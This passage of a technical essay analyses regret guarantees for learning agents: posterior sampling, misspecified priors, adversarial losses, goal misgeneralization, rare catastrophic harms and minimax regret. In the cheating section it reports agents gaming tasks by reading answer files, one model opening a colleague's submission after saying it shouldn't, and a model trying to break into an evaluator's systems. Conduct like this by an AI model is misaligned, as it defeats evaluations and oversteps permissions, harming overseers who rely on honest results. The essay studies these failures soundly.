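Over a million rounds, with the agent's probability now 10⁻¹², the agent still loses an average of 1/8 in reward per round, and the divergence has risen only to 13.1 nats. The model's average prediction loss, the usual measure of its error, barely registers the problem. Spread over 10,000 rewards from the risky arm, 8.5 nats is less than 0.001 nats per prediction. A developer who looked at this measure would see almost nothing wrong with the model, even though its agent forgoes a third of the available reward whenever the risky arm is good.

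The theorem's bound exceeds 1 per round here, so the example doesn't confirm the size of the penalty, but it does show that no general bound can have a penalty that shrinks as T grows. The example also doesn't contradict the theorems showing that posterior sampling recovers from any prior that doesn't exclude the truth. Those theorems keep the prior fixed as the run gets longer, whereas the prior in this example gets worse. If the truth's prior probability stayed at 10⁻⁸, the agent would first try the risky arm after about 100 million rounds and would usually learn from then on.

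The behaviour that fails here also makes a good prior valuable. Cai and colleagues prove that posterior sampling does little exploration of arms whose prior probability of being best is below 1/T. With 1,000 candidate articles and 10,000 rounds, informative headlines that leave ten articles plausible lower their bound on regret per round from 0.59 to 0.16. An agent that explored all 1,000 articles thoroughly would lose most of that gain.

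### When every candidate environment is wrong

An agent may also meet an environment to which its prior assigns zero probability. If it observes something that its prior ruled out, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, so the posterior is undefined. Simchowitz and colleagues let the agent adopt any belief in this case, such as its original prior. Their bound still holds because such histories are improbable when the total variation distance between the agent's prior and the true task distribution is small.

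More often, every observation is possible under some candidate environment, but none of the candidates is right. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* analyses a firm that learns about demand while it sets prices. The firm has an optimistic and a pessimistic model of demand, and uses posterior sampling to choose between the prices that are best under each. Both models are wrong about how strongly demand responds to price.

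The numbers in this table illustrate the paper's two main cases. For both firms, the recommended price is 6 under the optimistic model and 4 under the pessimistic one.

| Firm | Price | Demand predicted by optimistic model | Demand predicted by pessimistic model | True average demand | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimates price sensitivity | 6 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 54 |
| Overestimates price sensitivity | 4 | 16 | 8 | 11 | 44 |
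| Underestimates price sensitivity | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Underestimates price sensitivity | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 28 |

For the firm that overestimates price sensitivity, sales at each price favor the model under which that price is optimal. Sales of 9 at a price of 6 are closer to the optimistic prediction, while sales of 11 at a price of 4 are closer to the pessimistic one. The firm therefore settles permanently on one price, and luck in the early periods determines which. If it starts with even odds on the two models, it has a 50% chance of charging 4 forever and earning 10 less per period than it would at 6.

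The firm that underestimates price sensitivity never settles on a price. When it charges 6, its sales support the pessimistic model, under which the best price is 4, and when it charges 4, its sales support the optimistic model, under which the best price is 6. In the long run it charges each price half the time and loses an average of 5 per period. More data doesn't help this firm or the other one. The paper also finds that endless switching among all the candidate models is harder to sustain when there are more of them, so an agent with many wrong models will more often settle on one or a few.

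### Tests on tasks that pretraining left out

The density ratio is infinite for any task outside the pretraining distribution, yet trained networks often do well on such tasks. Lee and colleagues trained their bandit model on rewards with a standard deviation of 0.3 and tested it at noise levels not used in training. Its regret after 500 rounds remained competitive with that of standard bandit algorithms. It also handled win-or-lose rewards, although all its training rewards had been normally distributed.

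Each of these results is a mean over 200 test bandits. Even if the model had done well in all 200, the data would be compatible, at the 95% level, with failure in up to 1.5% of such bandits. The noise tests changed how reliable the evidence was but not which arms tended to be good. Testing an agent with the faulty prior in Cai and colleagues' example requires changing which arms tend to be good while keeping the evidence equally reliable.

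Lee and colleagues' Dark Room experiment tested a network on reward locations that it hadn't seen in training. The agent has 100 steps to search a 10 × 10 grid for a hidden goal, and it earns 1 for each step it spends there. They trained the network on 80 goal positions and tested it on the other 20. It was close to optimal on the new goals when given the record of an expert's run. When given the record of a random walk that earned 1.1 on average, it averaged 61.5. An agent that knew where the goal was could earn about 90.

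That average may combine two different outcomes. Lee and colleagues observed that the network went straight to the goal when the random walk had crossed it. If it did so in two-thirds of the runs and earned nothing in the rest, it would average about 60. They also picked the 20 held-out squares at random, so most of them probably border a square that was a goal in training. The test is good evidence that the network can fill gaps between familiar tasks, but weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

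Lee and colleagues also tested the network on a new task that combined parts of old ones. The training data contained expert runs for two of three tasks. When given runs from those two, the network produced a path that solved the third.

Performance on new tasks also depends on the number of distinct pretraining tasks. In 2023 Allan Raventós, Mansheej Paul and colleagues trained transformers to solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt, varying the number of distinct problems in training. With few problems, the network behaved like a Bayesian whose prior contained only those problems, and it did badly on new ones. Above a threshold, it came close to ridge regression, which is the Bayesian solution when the prior covers all possible problems. It therefore solved new problems well because it had stopped matching the Bayesian predictor for its actual training set, which violates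 posterior alignment. Regression involves no exploration, so the result doesn't show that an agent would seek evidence about an unfamiliar task.

Changing the training signal may make agents less dependent on the quality of their data. In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a transformer to estimate each action's future reward from the history, rather than to copy the recorded actions as in ordinary supervised training. They report strong gains over copying when the recorded actions were random. Their set-up allows training and test environments to come from different distributions, but they still bound an average over environments. The bound also loosens when the data-collecting policy rarely reached the relevant situations.

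### Three kinds of opponent

In all of these results, the deployment task is drawn at random. An adversary may instead study the agent and pick the fixed environment in which the agent does worst, in which case the relevant measure is worst-case regret. This can happen whenever an outsider controls part of what the agent interacts with, such as a website where it shops.

An adversary may find an environment where the agent has high regret even if it can only draw environments from the pretraining prior, test a copy of the agent in each, and keep the worst. If the agent's Bayesian regret is 20 over 10,000 rounds, each draw has at most a 0.4% chance of producing a regret of 5,000 or more. The chance of finding at least one such environment in n draws is therefore at most n × 0.4%. This bound is 40% for 100 draws and reaches 100% at 250, beyond which it no longer limits the adversary's chance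 of success.

An even stronger adversary changes the rewards while the agent is acting. Regret is then usually measured against the best single action in hindsight, given the rewards that actually occurred. Cai and colleagues point out that posterior sampling's average guarantee still holds under changing rewards if the changes are drawn from the agent's prior. An adversary can choose changes that don't follow that prior, so the guarantee may not hold.

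A simple case shows what can happen. The agent believes that arm A wins 90% of the time and arm B 10%, or the reverse, with equal probability. In fact, only B wins in odd rounds and only A wins in even rounds. Posterior sampling then goes through the same cycle forever:

1. In the odd round, it picks each arm with probability 0.5, so its expected reward is 0.5.
2. A loss on A and a win on B are equally strong evidence for B. Whichever it sees, its probability that B is better rises to 0.9.
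3. In the even round, it picks B with probability 0.9, but now only A wins. Its expected reward is 0.1.
4. Whatever it sees points towards A just as strongly, so its belief returns to exactly 0.5.

The agent earns 0.3 per round on average. Always playing either arm would earn 0.5, so regret grows by 0.2 per round and reaches 2,000 after 10,000 rounds. An adversary who watched the agent could produce this sequence by always making the arm it favours lose. Xu and Zeevi's algorithm, whose guarantee covers changing rewards, has regret of at most about 144 over the same period.

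This posterior sampler is easy to exploit because one observation makes it 90% confident. Other posterior samplers are much harder to exploit. If an agent sees the losses of all actions in every round and models them as normally distributed around fixed averages, posterior sampling amounts to adding random noise of order √t to each action's total loss so far and choosing the action with the lowest result. This is a version of follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm with sublinear regret against any sequence of bounded losses. Whether posterior sampling can withstand a changing environment therefore depends on its prior and on what it observes, and a theorem about average regret doesn't guarantee that either is suitable.

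### Language models against changing losses

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) tested language models in such environments. In each round, the model received the past losses of every action and assigned a probability to each action. GPT-4 usually had sublinear regret on random losses, losses that followed a trend, and in repeated games against other models. Its regret was sometimes lower than that of follow-the-perturbed-leader and follow-the-regularized-leader, another standard algorithm that favours actions with low total losses but penalises extreme probabilities.

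Park and colleagues ran GPT-4o for 500 rounds, giving it a summary of past losses instead of the full record. When the losses were uniformly random, its regret grew roughly like T^0.85, compared with T^0.60 for the regularized algorithm and T^0.52 for the perturbed one. At those rates, a run ten times as long would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about seven and the algorithms' regret by three to four. All three rates count as sublinear despite this large difference.

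The models' sensitivity to order helped them in some cases. One test sequence alternated between the two actions for a while and then made the first action lose in every round. GPT-4 did better than the best fixed action when it saw the full record, but had much higher regret than the standard algorithms when it saw only totals. An exact posterior sampler for a fixed bandit ignores the order of past results, as Chen and colleagues' tests assume. When rewards change over time, the order contains information that an agent can use to do better.

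Park and colleagues then designed two harder sequences. In the first, the good and bad actions swapped every round, and the losses were noisy. In the second, an adversary saw the model's probabilities each round, then gave a loss of 10 to the action with the higher probability and 0 to the other. An agent that puts all its probability on one action loses 10 in every round of the second sequence, while the better of the two fixed actions loses at most 5 on average, so the agent's regret grows by an average of at least 5 per round. Only an agent that randomises can avoid this.

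Across 20 repetitions of each game, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo showed statistically detectable sublinear regret. This does not prove that their regret is linear, and both models are several generations old. The result still matters for interpreting the theorems, because the same models had appeared to achieve sublinear regret on most sequences not designed against them.

Park and colleagues offer a possible reason for the good results. If training text pairs human decisions based on partial information with good actions, under certain assumptions a model that learns to predict those actions behaves like follow-the-perturbed-leader. They also note that training on fixed environments may limit a model's ability to handle adversarial ones.

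Park and colleagues propose training on regret directly. Their training loss, regret-loss, measures how much worse the model does than the best fixed action over a sequence of losses, so it doesn't require labels for the best action or a match to a posterior. Transformers trained this way had sublinear regret on both of the sequences where GPT-4 failed. For networks with a single self-attention layer, they prove that minimising this loss can produce follow-the-regularized-leader, whose regret guarantee holds for every sequence of bounded losses. The proof doesn't extend to full-sized language models. It also applies to agents that see the losses of actions they did not take, which agents that use software tools usually can't.

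## Rare environments with severe consequences

An agent can do its worst damage in a situation it almost never encounters. Suppose a coding agent often runs a command that empties a temporary folder, and on one server in a million someone has stored the only backups in that folder. If the reward function penalizes losing the backups only as much as failing any other task, the loss lowers the agent's average by a millionth of a task. The average can reflect the severity of the loss only if the penalty matches the harm, but a large penalty widens the range of rewards, which weakens the bounds in the regret theorems.

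### Bounded rewards

Regret bounds of this kind assume that rewards lie within a fixed range, and the bounds grow in proportion to its width. RAFA's bound depends on this width through L, the limit on the size of a reward plus the future value. The next table starts with the posterior-sampling version, whose bound does not contain κ, and assumes rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, a perfect planner and an expected fall in entropy of one nat. The future value is then at most 10, so L is 11. The table uses 1 for the constant that Liu and colleagues leave unspecified, then adds an outcome with a reward of −1,000,000 that the agent could cause at any step.

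| | Rewards from 0 to 1 | With the added harm |
|---|---|---|
| L | 11 | 11 million |
| Bound on regret over 10,000 steps | 11,100 | 11.1 billion |
| Bound per step | 1.1 | 1.1 million |
| Steps needed for a bound of 1.1 per step | 10,000 | 10¹⁶ |

The run must be a trillion times as long to give the same guarantee, because the bound per step shrinks only like 1/√T. Causing the harm at every step would give a regret of about 10 million per step, so over 10,000 steps the theorem still allows the harm on about one step in nine. A real agent may well do far better, but the theorem does not prove it.

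The bound is 11% of the largest possible loss in both columns. That may be acceptable for puzzles, but not for deleted backups. The wider range affects the planner less, because discounting shrinks distant rewards exponentially. To keep its error below 0.01, the planner must look ahead 199 steps instead of 68.

A developer could keep L small by raising every reward below −1 to −1, but the guarantee would then concern a reward that penalizes the harm the same as a failed puzzle. Suppose a shortcut gains 0.02 and has a 1% chance of causing the harm. With the penalty capped, that chance lowers the expected reward by only 0.01, so the shortcut is the best action and an agent that always takes it has no regret. With the full penalty, the same chance lowers the expected reward by 10,000.

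### Mistakes that stop counting

RAFA's regret compares the agent's policy at each step with the best policy from the state the agent has reached. If the agent has already caused irreversible damage, the best policy also starts from the damaged state.

Consider a system that is either working or broken. While it works, the agent can be careful, for a reward of 0.9, or slow, for a reward of 0.8. It can also take a shortcut that gives a reward of 1 and breaks the system permanently. Once the system is broken, every action gives 0. With γ = 0.9, being careful forever has a value of 9, being slow forever has a value of 8, and the shortcut has a value of 1.

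| Policy | Total reward over 10,000 steps | Shortfall from the careful policy | RAFA's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Always slow | 8,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Shortcut in the first step | 1 | 8,999 | 8 |

The shortcut adds 9 − 1 = 8 to the regret in the first step and nothing afterwards, because no policy can earn anything in the broken state. The slow policy adds 1 in every step. By this measure, the shortcut, which destroys the system at once, is 1,250 times better than the slow policy, which keeps it running a little inefficiently. The shortcut's regret stays at 8 however long the run is, so it easily meets a √T bound.

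If the broken system also incurred a penalty of 1 per step forever, the shortfall would be 18,998 and RAFA's regret would be 17. The regret includes the future damage once, at the step where the agent causes it, but discounting with γ = 0.9 makes a permanent loss count only as much as ten undiscounted steps of that loss.

Regret is defined this way because some losses are unavoidable. Suppose an agent must choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later step, the other to nothing, and the agent cannot go back. Any algorithm picks the wrong door at least half the time in one of the two possible environments, and if regret counted all the reward lost from the start, it would grow linearly there. Measuring regret from the state reached excludes this loss, but it also excludes the reward later lost to avoidable mistakes, such as taking the shortcut. Other theorems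 rely on assumptions that rule out the problem. Osband and colleagues assume that the process restarts after a fixed number of steps, and Agrawal and Jia assume that the agent can always get back to where it was.

### When training rarely separates two goals

A high average also does not always show which goal an agent has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does as well there as one that has learned to go to the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else in deployment, the first mouse will still run competently to the corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but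 uses them for a goal that its designers did not intend.

Each maze is called a level, and the unintended goal is called a proxy. A level separates the goals if some policy that is best for the proxy earns at least C less on the true goal than the best possible policy. These levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. In all other levels, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal.

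Training never optimises perfectly, so they suppose that it may produce any policy whose average return is within a small slack ε of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 states that if α is at most ε, one of these near-optimal policies pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC of the true return there. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. In training it loses nothing on levels that do not separate the goals and at most 1 on each of the others, so

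$$\text{average loss in training}\le(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot 1=\alpha\le\varepsilon.$$

If α and ε are both 1%, C = 0.9, and deployment contains only separating levels, a policy can come within 1% of the best training average and still lose more than 90% of the available return in deployment. The same calculation shows how an agent with low Bayesian regret can fail in a rare environment. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Whether training produces it depends on which goals the network learns most easily.

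Theorem 2 concerns policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. In these mazes the smallest achievable is zero, because the mouse sees the whole maze and some policy is therefore best in every level at once. Average regret in deployment cannot exceed worst-case regret, so

$$\text{average regret in deployment}\le\text{worst-case regret}\le 0+\varepsilon.$$

This holds for every deployment distribution over the same levels, whatever α was. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best average return on every distribution must have near-minimax regret. If the search for the worst level is imperfect, its error adds to ε.

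### Results in the mazes

The experiments used three kinds of 13 × 13 maze. One was the maze with the cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% for comparison, and tested each trained agent on 256 levels from the generator for separating levels. Ordinary training drew its levels from a fixed distribution. In regret-based training, the agent trained on a store of 4,096 levels that an adversary kept because the agent's regret seemed highest on them. The simpler of the two adversaries drew new levels only from the training distribution. The other, ACCEL, also edited stored levels,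 for instance by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Pursued the proxy until α was about 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Worked from about 1% | Worked at some lower shares |
| Keys and chests | Pursued the proxy until α was about 10% | Worked at some lower shares, but ACCEL with estimated regrets did worse than ordinary training |

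The agents that failed had kept their skills. They earned high returns on the familiar levels, and in the test levels they were good at reaching the corner or the dish. In the corner mazes, even several separating levels in every hundred were too few for ordinary training to prevent this failure, although the agents never received a reward for reaching the corner itself.

Regret-based training failed for more than one reason. An adversary that could only reuse levels from the training distribution could not concentrate on separating levels if it hardly ever drew one. In the key mazes, the adversary also misjudged regret, because it estimated the best possible return in a level from the highest return any agent had achieved there in training. With few chests, agents rarely earned a high return by chance, so the estimates were too low and the adversary favoured the wrong levels. When the researchers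 computed the best return exactly, ACCEL worked at every positive α they tested, down to one separating level in 100,000. It even worked at α = 0 if its edits could move the cheese or change the balance of keys and chests. But a real designer might not know which feature to vary, and usually cannot compute the best possible return outside a small maze.

They also tried an adversary that looked for levels with low return instead of high regret. About 80% of the levels it stored were mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of the usual training levels, and the mouse learned almost nothing. A regret-based adversary soon discards such mazes, because regret is zero where no policy can do better. This helps when an adversary chooses training levels, but for the same reason RAFA's regret does not reveal a broken system.

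### Agents that cannot see which environment they are in

The mouse sees the walls and the cheese, so it has nothing to find out about its level, and all its regret comes from pursuing the wrong goal. A language model learning in context does not see which environment it is in and has to explore, so even the best policy has some regret. The experiments therefore give evidence about which goals training instils, but little about whether an agent will look for signs of a rare environment.

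Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version of Theorem 2 for agents that cannot observe the level. The loss in deployment can then exceed ε by the difference between the minimax regret over all levels and the lowest average regret achievable on the deployment levels. In the first example with arms A and B, the minimax regret is 0.495, and always choosing A has no regret in θ₁. If deployment consists only of θ₁, the theorem therefore allows an unnecessary loss of 0.495.

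That loss is small, but one very hard environment can make it large. If the class also includes the two doors, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least about 5,000 over 10,000 steps, counting all reward lost from the start. A policy could then lose up to 5,000 in every other environment without raising its worst-case regret.

Theorem 2 also requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels, which is hard to ensure outside a maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may misspecify the reward in exactly those levels. An adversary that finds the levels with the highest regret would then train the agent more on a wrong reward.

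### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that expected reward already gives rare disasters their proper weight, provided the agent's probabilities are correct and its reward includes each harm at its full size. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 unit of reward, but in one environment in a million it destroys data worth 10 million units. The expected loss is 10, so an agent that maximises expected reward avoids the shortcut. If the data were worth only 1,000, the expected loss would be 0.001, and refusing the shortcut would be too cautious. An agent that ignored probabilities could hardly act, since almost any action ends in disaster in some conceivable environment.

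The reply is correct as decision theory, and low Bayesian regret would be valuable under a reward that counts the harm in full. If an agent's Bayesian regret were 20 under such a reward, environments in which it lost 10 million could have a combined prior probability of at most two in a million. But a theorem whose bound scales with L cannot establish regret as low as 20 in any realistic run.

The reply also doesn't cover every agent in the theorems. A posterior sampler draws an environment where the shortcut is safe 999,999 times in a million, and each time it takes the shortcut. It would do the same if the data were worth a billion times more, because the size of a loss affects its choice only within the environment it has drawn. The basic version of RAFA averages over environments, so in theory it would avoid the shortcut. In RAFA's published tree search, however, the language model generates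 only one next state for each candidate action. A one-in-a-million outcome would almost never appear in a plan, so the agent would avoid the shortcut only if the Critic's score happened to reflect the danger.

The premise about probabilities is doubtful for a pretrained model, because its prior reflects what people wrote, and people write about accidents for reasons other than how often they happen. News and fiction may give some disasters too high a probability in the prior, while a fault in one company's backup script may not appear in the training data at all.

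A small error in prediction can also lead to a large error in a decision. Suppose a command usually gains 1 but causes a harm of 1,000,000 once in 10,000 uses, and the model puts the chance of harm at one in 10 million. The expected harm is then 0.1 by the model's estimate, which is less than the gain, so the model runs the command. The true expected harm is 100. The error would barely change average prediction loss, as in Cai and colleagues' example of the risky arm. Experience would correct the estimate only after thousands of uses, and if the harm is irreversible, learning from its first occurrence is too late.

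The premise about the reward is more clearly false. The reward in a regret theorem is whatever the environment returns, which for most agents is some measure of task success. In RAFA's household tasks, the Critic scores how much of the goal the agent has completed. An agent that broke a vase on the way to the fridge would get the same score, and have the same regret, as one that did not.

Agents do exploit such gaps. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gave AI agents difficult assignments and an opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent had to use the contents of a photograph to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata pointed to a file with the exact coordinates. Reading the file counted as cheating. If the reward measured only the accuracy of the answer, an agent that read the file would have zero regret. An agent may cheat even when it knows the norm. After a checker had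 rejected seven of its protein designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened it in its next action.

### What an average rate of misbehaviour hides

To penalize cheating appropriately, a reward would have to reflect how bad each case was. Published rates rarely show this. In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models exploited loopholes instead of doing the task, across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%. Grok 4.7 was at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

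If the 25 scenarios have equal weight, a rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the rest. A rate of 4.1% could mean that it cheats in every run of one scenario. Suppose cheating causes a loss of 1,000 in one scenario and 1 in each of the other 24. At an average rate of 0.8%, the expected loss per run is 0.33 if the model cheats equally often in every scenario, 8 if it cheats only in the high-loss scenario, and 0.008 if it cheats only in one of the others.

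CheatBench publishes a rate for each of its ten categories, and the rates differ as much as in the example. The table shows some of them, in percent.

| Model | Average of all ten | Mathematical research | Competition drawing | Menial computation | Knowledge work | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 90 | 43 | 100 | 10 |
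| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 55 | 0 |

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same average cheating rate, but a firm using them to prepare client documents would see cheating in every run with one and in about half with the other. Opus 5.5 has by far the lowest average of the nine agents tested and did not cheat in five categories, but it cheated in most attempts at mathematical research. With category rates, users can replace the benchmark's equal weights with the mix of tasks they expect. The averages depend heavily on that mix. Opus 5.5 scores 4.1% on one benchmark and 11% on the other, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash swap places in the ranking.

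Rates for each scenario still don't measure severity. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. A cheating rate counts this run the same as a run where a model looks up a solution online. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same.

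Random testing is also slow to find rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, testers would need about three million runs without seeing it. They can avoid most of that effort by deliberately building the dangerous situation, but only if they have thought of it. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

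## Minimax regret and criteria between the average and the worst case

A worst-case regret bound covers every environment in a class, including ones no tester has thought of. A basic theorem equates the minimax regret of the class with a particular Bayesian regret, so a Bayesian guarantee can be mistaken for a worst-case guarantee.

### The minimax theorem

The theorem treats learning as a game in which the agent chooses a policy, "nature" chooses an environment, and the agent's regret is nature's gain. If the agent has to reveal its policy first, nature picks the environment where that policy does worst, and the agent's best result is the minimax regret. Suppose instead that nature goes first and announces a prior. The agent then responds with the policy that has the lowest Bayesian regret under that prior. According to the theorem, the order makes no difference:

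$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}R(\pi,\theta)=\max_{P}\min_{\pi}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,R(\pi,\theta).$$

Statisticians call the prior that achieves the maximum on the right the least favourable prior.

The right-hand side can never exceed the left, because a policy's average regret cannot exceed its worst-case regret. For the two sides to be equal, the agent must be allowed to randomise, among other conditions. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves equality for a finite set of Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, known rewards and a fixed horizon. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) allows continuous states and actions, provided that regret is bounded, the environments form a compact set and each policy's regret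 varies continuously with the environment. For bandits, *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) requires only a finite number of actions, and its result holds even if an adversary sets every round's losses in advance.

The first example with arms A and B shows how the two sides come to be equal. Its minimax regret over 100 rounds was 50/101, or about 0.495. The least favourable prior gives probability 100/101 to θ₁, where B is worthless, 1/101 to θ₃, where B is best, and nothing to θ₂. For a policy that tries B with probability q, the earlier lower bounds on regret in θ₁ and θ₃ give a Bayesian regret of at least

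$$\frac{100}{101}\cdot 0.5q+\frac{1}{101}\cdot 50(1-q)=\frac{50}{101}.$$

The q cancels, so no policy can do better than 0.495 under this prior. "Always A" and "try B once" both achieve it.

### Why the theorem does not protect a given agent

"Always A" is therefore an optimal response to the least favourable prior, but it loses the full 50 in θ₃. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn about this problem. Several policies typically tie under the least favourable prior, and the minimax policy has to mix them in the right proportions, here by trying B with probability 100/101. Posterior sampling doesn't produce this mixture either. Starting from the least favourable prior, it tries B with probability 1/101 in each round, and its regret in θ₃ is about 31.5.

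An agent with some other prior is no more certain to achieve the minimax value. Russo and Van Roy's theorem limits posterior sampling's Bayesian regret to 83 for two arms and 10,000 rounds, under every prior. By the minimax theorem, some policy therefore has a regret of about 83 or less in every environment. Posterior sampling from the pretraining prior is not such a policy, because it had a regret of 4,975 in the one-in-a-million environment.

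Lattimore and Szepesvári use the same argument to prove that the minimax regret of a K-armed bandit is at most √(2KT). They note that the argument proves a suitable policy exists but doesn't show how to construct one. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) also uses Bayesian algorithms to deduce that algorithms with worst-case guarantees exist. Xu and Zeevi instead give an explicit algorithm.

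Pretraining is also unlikely to produce a least favourable prior, because such a prior describes the environments that are hardest to learn, whether or not they are common. Kleine Buening and colleagues computed one for two win-or-lose arms and a discount factor of 0.9. It gave both arms the same distribution of win rates, with slightly more weight near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior. The worst prior changed with the discount factor and the number of arms, so no single cautious prior suits every problem.

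### The price of favouring likely environments

An agent could try to have very low regret in likely environments and acceptable regret everywhere else. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, shows how little room there is for this when rewards are noisy. For each arm i, let B_i be the most the agent can lose, in any environment, compared with always playing that arm. Up to constant factors, an algorithm can achieve a set of values below T exactly when

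$$B_i\ \ge\ \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{T}{B_j}\quad\text{for every arm } i.$$

With two arms, this means that B₁ × B₂ must be at least T. Over a million rounds, an agent that treats the arms equally can keep both values at about 1,000. Reducing the value for one arm to 100 raises the other to 10,000, and reducing it to 10 raises the other to 100,000. These figures ignore constants. With the constants in Lattimore's lower bound, an agent whose regret against one arm never exceeds 10 must still have regret of at least 1,300 against the other in some environment. The tradeoff is worse with more arms. With ten, the balanced value is 3,000 for each arm, and reducing it to 300 for one arm raises it to 30,000 for each of the other nine.

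The proof for two arms uses a safe arm and a risky arm, much like Liu and Li's bandit:

1. Suppose the agent never loses more than B₂ against the risky arm. Consider an environment where the risky arm is better by ε = 4B₂/T. The agent must play it in at least three quarters of the rounds there, or it would lose more than B₂.
2. In a second environment the risky arm is worse by ε, and the agent should mostly avoid it. Noise hides the difference between the environments until the agent has tried the risky arm on the order of 1/ε² times.
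3. Each of those tries costs ε in the second environment, so the agent loses on the order of 1/ε there, which is proportional to T/B₂.

In Liu and Li's result, posterior sampling has regret of order √(T/p) in an environment with small prior probability p, and √(pT) in the likely one. The product of these rates is T, so posterior sampling is on the frontier for such a pair of environments. No other algorithm could match its low regret in the likely environment and do much better in the unlikely one.

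However, how much regret an agent must accept in one environment to reduce it in another depends on the noise and on what the agent observes. If one try reveals the environment, as in the examples with arms A and B, an agent can protect itself in the rare environment for a loss of 0.5. Lattimore contrasts bandits with problems where the learner sees every action's reward in every round. In those problems, a learner that gives action i a prior weight of ρ_i has a regret of order √(T log(1/ρ_i)) against it. Ignoring constants, its regret over a million rounds could be about 1 against a favourite action and 3,700 against an action with a weight of one in a million. In a bandit, a regret of 1 against one arm means a regret proportional to T against the other.

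*Causal Bandits* (2024) finds a similar product rule for an algorithm that favours a class of "benign" environments, where it can learn about many actions through a few variables. Suppose there are 100 actions, four possible values of those variables and a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 2,000 over benign environments and 10,000 over all environments. An algorithm that achieves the 2,000 has a worst-case regret of at least 50,000 over the other environments.

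### Objections to worst-case regret

If a class of environments is rich enough, every policy has linear worst-case regret. Suppose an agent has 10,000 steps and chooses one of a million commands at each step. Exactly one command earns a reward of 1 each time the agent issues it, and the rest earn nothing. If each command is equally likely to be the right one, the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever trying it, so its average regret, and therefore its worst-case regret, is at least 9,900 out of 10,000.

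More time doesn't help if the feedback is uninformative. In partial monitoring, a generalisation of bandits, the agent sees a signal that may not reveal its reward. Lattimore and Szepesvári report that with finitely many actions and outcomes, minimax regret is either zero or grows like √T, T^(2/3) or T. It grows like T when an agent must choose between two styles of message and never learns which one its readers prefer. In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024) also prove that worst-case regret is linear for an agent that gains no information about the best action. Irreversible mistakes, such as choosing the wrong one of two unmarked doors, also make worst-case regret linear. If every policy has a worst-case regret close to the maximum, the criterion hardly distinguishes a good policy from a useless one.

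Another objection is that protecting against implausible environments reduces reward in likely ones. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5, and each of 1,000 others has a one-in-a-million chance of being an arm that always pays 1 and otherwise always pays nothing. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that tries all the others once loses 500 in the usual case, where none of them pays. An agent that never tries them loses 5,000 if one does pay, but this happens in about one run in a thousand, so its average regret is about 5. Minimax regret favours the agent that tries them all because its worst-case regret is lower, even though its average regret is about a hundred times as high.

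The class need not contain every conceivable environment. Agrawal and Jia, for example, prove a useful bound by excluding processes in which mistakes cannot be undone. To restrict the class, a designer has to judge which environments are possible but doesn't have to assign them probabilities.

That judgment still matters a lot because the bound offers no protection in environments outside the class. A developer who wants to publish a low bound has a reason to choose a small class, while a customer whose only backups are in a temporary folder would want the class to include that case. The mathematics is equally valid for either class, so the choice needs a separate justification and should be public for the same reason a prior should be.

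### The worst case over a set of priors

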